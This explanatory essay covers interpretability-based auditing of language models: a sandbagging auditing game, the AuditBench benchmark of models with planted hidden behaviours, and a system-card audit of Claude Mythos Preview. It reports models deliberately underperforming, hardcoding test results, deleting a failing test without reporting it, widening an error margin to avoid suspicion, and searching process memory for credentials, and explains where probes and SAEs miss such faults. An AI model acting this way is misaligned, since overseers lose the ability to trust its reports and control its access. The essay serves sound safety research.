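Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a harder game that also counted false alarms. Sandbagging means hiding one's abilities in a test. A red team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on at least one test. The other three were benign. The red team could give any model harmless oddities, such as a habit of using double negatives, to mislead the auditors. A blue team of three or four auditors had to decide which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

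The teams first played a trial game with simpler models. In the first phase of the final game, the blue team could read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes to the activations. In the second phase, it could also train the models.

| | Time | Sandbagging models caught | Benign models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial game | 40 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Final game, without training | 160 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
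| Final game, with training | 80 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

The three audits had the same hit rate, with the blue team catching one sandbagging model each time, but they were not equally good because their false alarm rates differed. In the first phase of the final game, the blue team flagged every benign model but only half of the sandbagging ones, so a flag was no reason to suspect a model. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that five models are too few to estimate either rate precisely.

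One of the benign models, Yew, was a copy of a small model that the blue team already knew to be harmless, with added layers that did nothing. The team expected a model of Yew's size to be more capable, so it found Yew's mistakes suspicious.

The best evidence in the first phase came from probes that the blue team had trained on the models' internal activations to tell honest statements from dishonest ones. The probes gave high scores to a sandbagging model called Cedar on many of the tests. But they also gave high scores to double negatives in other models, and the team had no reliable way to correct for this. It therefore didn't trust the probes enough to act on them, and failed to identify Cedar as sandbagging.

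Once training was allowed, the team trained each model on one correct solution to a test question and measured how much the model's score rose. This exposed Cedar. The training also raised one benign model's score on science questions by 10 percentage points, so the team continued to suspect that model.

The other sandbagging model, Oak, underperformed on only one test, a set of computer-security puzzles that required tool use. The team ran out of time to set up training on such tasks, so it wrongly judged Oak to be benign. Taylor and colleagues later found that training on a single puzzle would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. Training on other tasks had no such effect.

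### A relevant latent that was not on the shortlist

The blue team did not use SAEs during the game because training one for each model would have taken too long. Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs afterwards, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. They used public SAEs that Goodfire had made for Llama 3.3 70B, the model the red team had used to build Cedar and Oak.

On the tests, the most active latents in Cedar and Oak included some for programming errors, hedging and refusal. In the original Llama model, more of the top latents concerned the task itself, such as step-by-step reasoning. This difference might have been a useful clue, but the original model's most active latent was one for refusing unethical requests, although the model had not refused anything. An auditor who saw this might have wrongly concluded that the original model had a planted fault.

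Latent 17006, labeled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information", seemed more relevant. Relative to its level in ordinary chat, it was more active in Cedar during sandbagging than in Cedar at full strength or in the original Llama. But it was not among the most active latents, so an auditor who read only those would have missed it. The comparison that revealed it also required models that the blue team did not have. The latent's activity was only weakly related to how much Cedar underperformed.

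Taylor and colleagues remain "largely divided" on how much sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would have helped the blue team. Latent 17006 matters to the question of completeness because the SAE dictionary did contain it. Auditors usually shorten a dictionary to a list they can read, and that list can leave out an entry they need. A larger dictionary would make this problem worse.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

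Sheshadri and colleagues built a benchmark large enough to compare auditing tools. They chose 14 behaviours, including constant flattery, inventing citations about AI safety and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, for 56 models in total. They trained two of the four on documents describing the behaviour and two on example conversations. One model in each pair was harder to get to confess.

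The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without access to the model's internals. With this tool, another AI wrote many varied openings, and the model continued them as plain text instead of as a chat assistant. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Steering the activations towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent, because the steered models' answers often described faults they didn't have and the agent investigated those faults.

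Whether access to a model's internals helped the auditing agent depended on the model. For the document-trained models that confessed more readily, the five tools that used internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. For the models that were harder to get a confession from, the same tools lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points compared with chat alone. In the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and resisted confession best, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

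SAEs did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE's latents for AI governance and criticism of government gave the agent ideas for what to ask. The agent succeeded 14 times with a tool that describes activations in words, and 15 times with each of two tools that needed no access to the model's internals.

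Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE results included a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint. The auditing agent asked general questions about puzzles and code but never checked for that kind of cheating. The argument for listing every feature depends on the auditor recognising a harmful mechanism from the list, which this agent failed to do, though a more capable one might have succeeded.

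The SAE results may understate what a dictionary could find. Goodfire had made the SAEs for the original Llama, so none of the latents could have been learned for a planted behaviour. The tool also collected latents only while the model answered 50 general prompts. One planted behaviour was to hide messages in the output only when the context suggested that the model was producing training data for another AI. General prompts are unlikely to activate that mechanism.

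### An audit before a real release

Before a real release, no one has a complete list of the model's faults to check an audit against. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. The card includes a long investigation of the model's internals.

The researchers trained an SAE on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. They picked latents for concepts they had listed in advance, such as deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on tasks, and added others they noticed along the way. They periodically sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged those in which one of these latents was unusually active. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones. This is a targeted audit on a large scale, because it depends on choosing the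 concepts first.

The audit found real misbehaviour. In one transcript, the model searched the computer's files for the grading criteria for its work while a latent for "strategic manipulation" was active. In a separate investigation, the researchers examined a case where an early version of the model had accidentally seen an answer it was not supposed to look at. It submitted the answer anyway and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion. No worrying latents were active when it wrote the search that revealed the answer, which suggests that the search was an honest mistake, but latents for cheating and for avoiding suspicion became active afterwards.

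The researchers also used an activation verbaliser, a model trained to describe activations in words. It can invent details, so they relied on it mainly when the same idea recurred in its descriptions. In simulated conversations designed to test the audited model's conduct, 7.6 per cent of its turns showed signs that it represented the situation as a test, and most of these signs appeared only in the activations. The researchers found such signs in seven of about 2,700 turns of real coding work.

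The clearest evidence about completeness comes from a case in which the model had to repair code without modifying the tests. Its repair broke another test, so it deleted that test and did not mention the deletion in its report. According to the verbaliser, the model was reasoning about a grader on roughly 10 per cent of the tokens. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) showed a latent for knowingly breaking rules but nothing about graders, so an auditor with only the SAE would have had no reason to suspect a gap. Anthropic trusted the verbaliser and suspected that the SAE might be too small to have learned the relevant feature.

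Anthropic also had moderate confidence, which didn't depend on listing the model's features, that the model was not good enough at keeping secrets to get a coherent hidden objective past the assessment. In one test, the model had to take a certain action 1 per cent of the time, because a model that misbehaves rarely might look harmless in a small test but still misbehave in wide use. In 4,000 attempts, it should have taken the action about 40 times. It did so 18 times when the researchers suggested a way of choosing at random, twice when the prompt contained a random string, and never in the other three conditions. Anthropic warns that the tests did not closely match the situations of concern and that the model could have underperformed on purpose. The argument also doesn't cover a harmful mechanism that the model isn't trying to hide, such as one that only a rare input activates.

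The investigation used several early versions of the model. The researchers found that a latent's effect on behaviour often changed later in training, so what they learned about a latent in an early version may not hold for the version that partners received.

Newer cards continue this kind of work. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless actions and that its internals indicate awareness that these actions are transgressive. The card for the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), also has a section on their internals. In a review of that card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively accepts that the risk from misalignment remains low.

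### A latent's label and its effect

The Mythos Preview card also shows why an auditor should not infer what a latent does from its label. An early version of the model had to submit a signed code change but lacked the credentials. It searched the computer for them, including the memory of another running program, while a latent labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active.

According to the card, the model in Anthropic's experiment searched for credentials less often whether the researchers weakened the latent or strengthened it. When they weakened it, the model didn't consider searching and tried to do the task by ordinary means. When they strengthened it, the model often stopped and refused the task as unsafe. In some other situations, strengthening a latent of this kind moderately made misbehaviour more common, and refusals took over only at higher strengths. The blog Astral Codex Ten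 gives a different account, in which blocking such latents made the model more aggressive because it could no longer think "this is risky, so I shouldn't do it".

According to Anthropic, these latents represent both the forbidden action and the fact that it is bad, so slight activity introduces the idea of the action while strong activity triggers a refusal. The blog's warning is therefore reasonable, even though the card does not report the result the blog describes. An auditor who removed a latent because its label sounded dangerous might also weaken the model's tendency to refuse.

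Pleasant labels can be just as misleading. Adding the directions for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made an earlier version of the model more likely to take destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, because it deliberated less before acting. Directions for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect.

### What a hit rate says about coverage

An audit's success rate on planted faults would apply to natural faults only if the planted ones were like a random sample of them, and people choose which faults to plant. An audit that finds 58 per cent of planted faults may therefore have found a different share of the model's natural faults, and it may also have examined a different share of its mechanisms.

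Software engineers have long estimated the number of bugs in a program by planting extra ones and counting how many are found. The same method can estimate how many faults an audit has missed, but the result depends on whether planted faults are as easy to find as natural ones. Suppose auditors find 40 of 50 planted faults and 12 natural ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the auditors have found 80 per cent of the natural faults, so there are 15 in total and the audit has missed 3. If natural faults are only half as easy to find, the auditors have found 40 per cent of them, so there are 30 and the audit has missed 18.

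Planted faults may well be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of its representations, whereas a natural fault might be more spread out. Their agent was also told that there was something to find, and it had ten guesses. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

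In other ways, planted faults may be harder to find than natural ones. The red team in the sandbagging game designed its models to defeat the auditors. Taylor and colleagues point out that their models had learned directly when to underperform, while a model that developed sandbagging on its own might need to reason about it in writing, where a monitor could see it. They also suspect that training recovered their models' hidden abilities more easily than it would a natural sandbagger's. Whether a planted fault is unusually hard or easy to find can therefore depend on the method.

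A benchmark may count a real discovery as a failure. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the original Llama's own quirks, so an agent could correctly report one of them and get no credit.

A hit rate is also less informative when it is based on few different faults. An audit that always found 8 of the 14 behaviours and never found the other 6 would score close to 58 per cent. If the 14 were a random sample of all faults, finding 8 would be compatible with a true rate of about 29 to 82 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). Running more audits on the same models would not narrow this range.

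Repeating an audit does not necessarily find what it missed before, because the chance of detection varied widely between models. With chat alone, the agent found a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but it rarely noticed that another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. If every model had the same 35.5 per cent chance of being caught in each audit, 16 audits would miss fewer than one fault in a thousand.

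### Estimating what two audits both missed

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and counting how many of the next catch have marks. Auditors could use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of natural faults in a model without planting any.

Suppose one audit finds n₁ faults, a separate audit finds n₂, and m faults appear in both reports. The second audit has found m of the n₁ faults known from the first, so its hit rate is about m/n₁. If it has the same hit rate for all N faults in the model, then n₂ is about N × m/n₁, which gives

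N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

For example, if one audit finds 12 faults, another finds 10, and both find 6 of the same faults, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. Together the audits have found 16 different faults, so about 4 remain.

The formula assumes that a fault found by one audit is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. This assumption fails when the audits share blind spots. Suppose the model has another 20 faults that neither audit can detect, perhaps because both used the same collection of text and none of it contains the triggers. The two reports would not change, so the estimate would still be 20, although the true number would be 40.

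The estimate can be far too low even if every fault is detectable. Suppose a model has 20 easy faults and 20 hard ones, and two audits each independently find 80 per cent of the easy faults and 10 per cent of the hard ones. On average, each audit finds 18 faults, and both find about 13 of the same ones, nearly all easy. The estimate is then 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25, compared with the true total of 40.

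| | True number of faults | Found by at least one audit | Estimated total | Estimated missed | Really missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All faults equally easy to find | 20 | 16 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 more that neither audit can find | 40 | 16 | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| 20 easy and 20 hard | 40 | 23 | 25 | 2 | 17 |

More generally, let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that the two audits find a particular fault. With many faults, the estimate comes to about

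N × (average p₁) × (average p₂) / (average of p₁ × p₂)

The estimate is too low when the same faults are easy for both audits to find, because the average of the products is then larger than the product of the averages. It is too high when one audit is good at finding the faults that the other is bad at finding.

Auditors can therefore improve the estimate by choosing methods with different strengths. On AuditBench, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits with chat alone and 30.9 per cent when it could read transcripts from Petri, an automated tool that acts out long conversations with a model. With the transcripts, it caught models that defer to users even when the users are wrong in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17 with chat alone. It caught models with the animal-welfare behaviour in 37 of 64, down from 60. For these two behaviours alone, the formula would overestimate the total by only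 about 3 per cent. However, Sheshadri and colleagues picked them out because the results differed so much, and a behaviour that both set-ups usually miss would lower the estimate.

Mistakes in the reports can instead raise the estimate. If each audit in the first example also reported 3 faults that did not exist, all of them different, the estimate would rise from 20 to 15 × 13 / 6, or about 33. The estimate also rises if two auditors describe the same fault in different words and nobody notices the match. One planted behaviour on AuditBench was growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, which agents mistook for sycophancy. When there are only a few matches, missing one changes the estimate a lot. If auditors recognised 5 of the 6 matches, the estimate would be 24, and if they recognised 3, it would be 40.

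Researchers could test capture–recapture on planted faults, because they would know the true number and could measure the estimate's error. That error would apply to natural faults only if the two audits had the same shared blind spots for natural faults as for planted ones.
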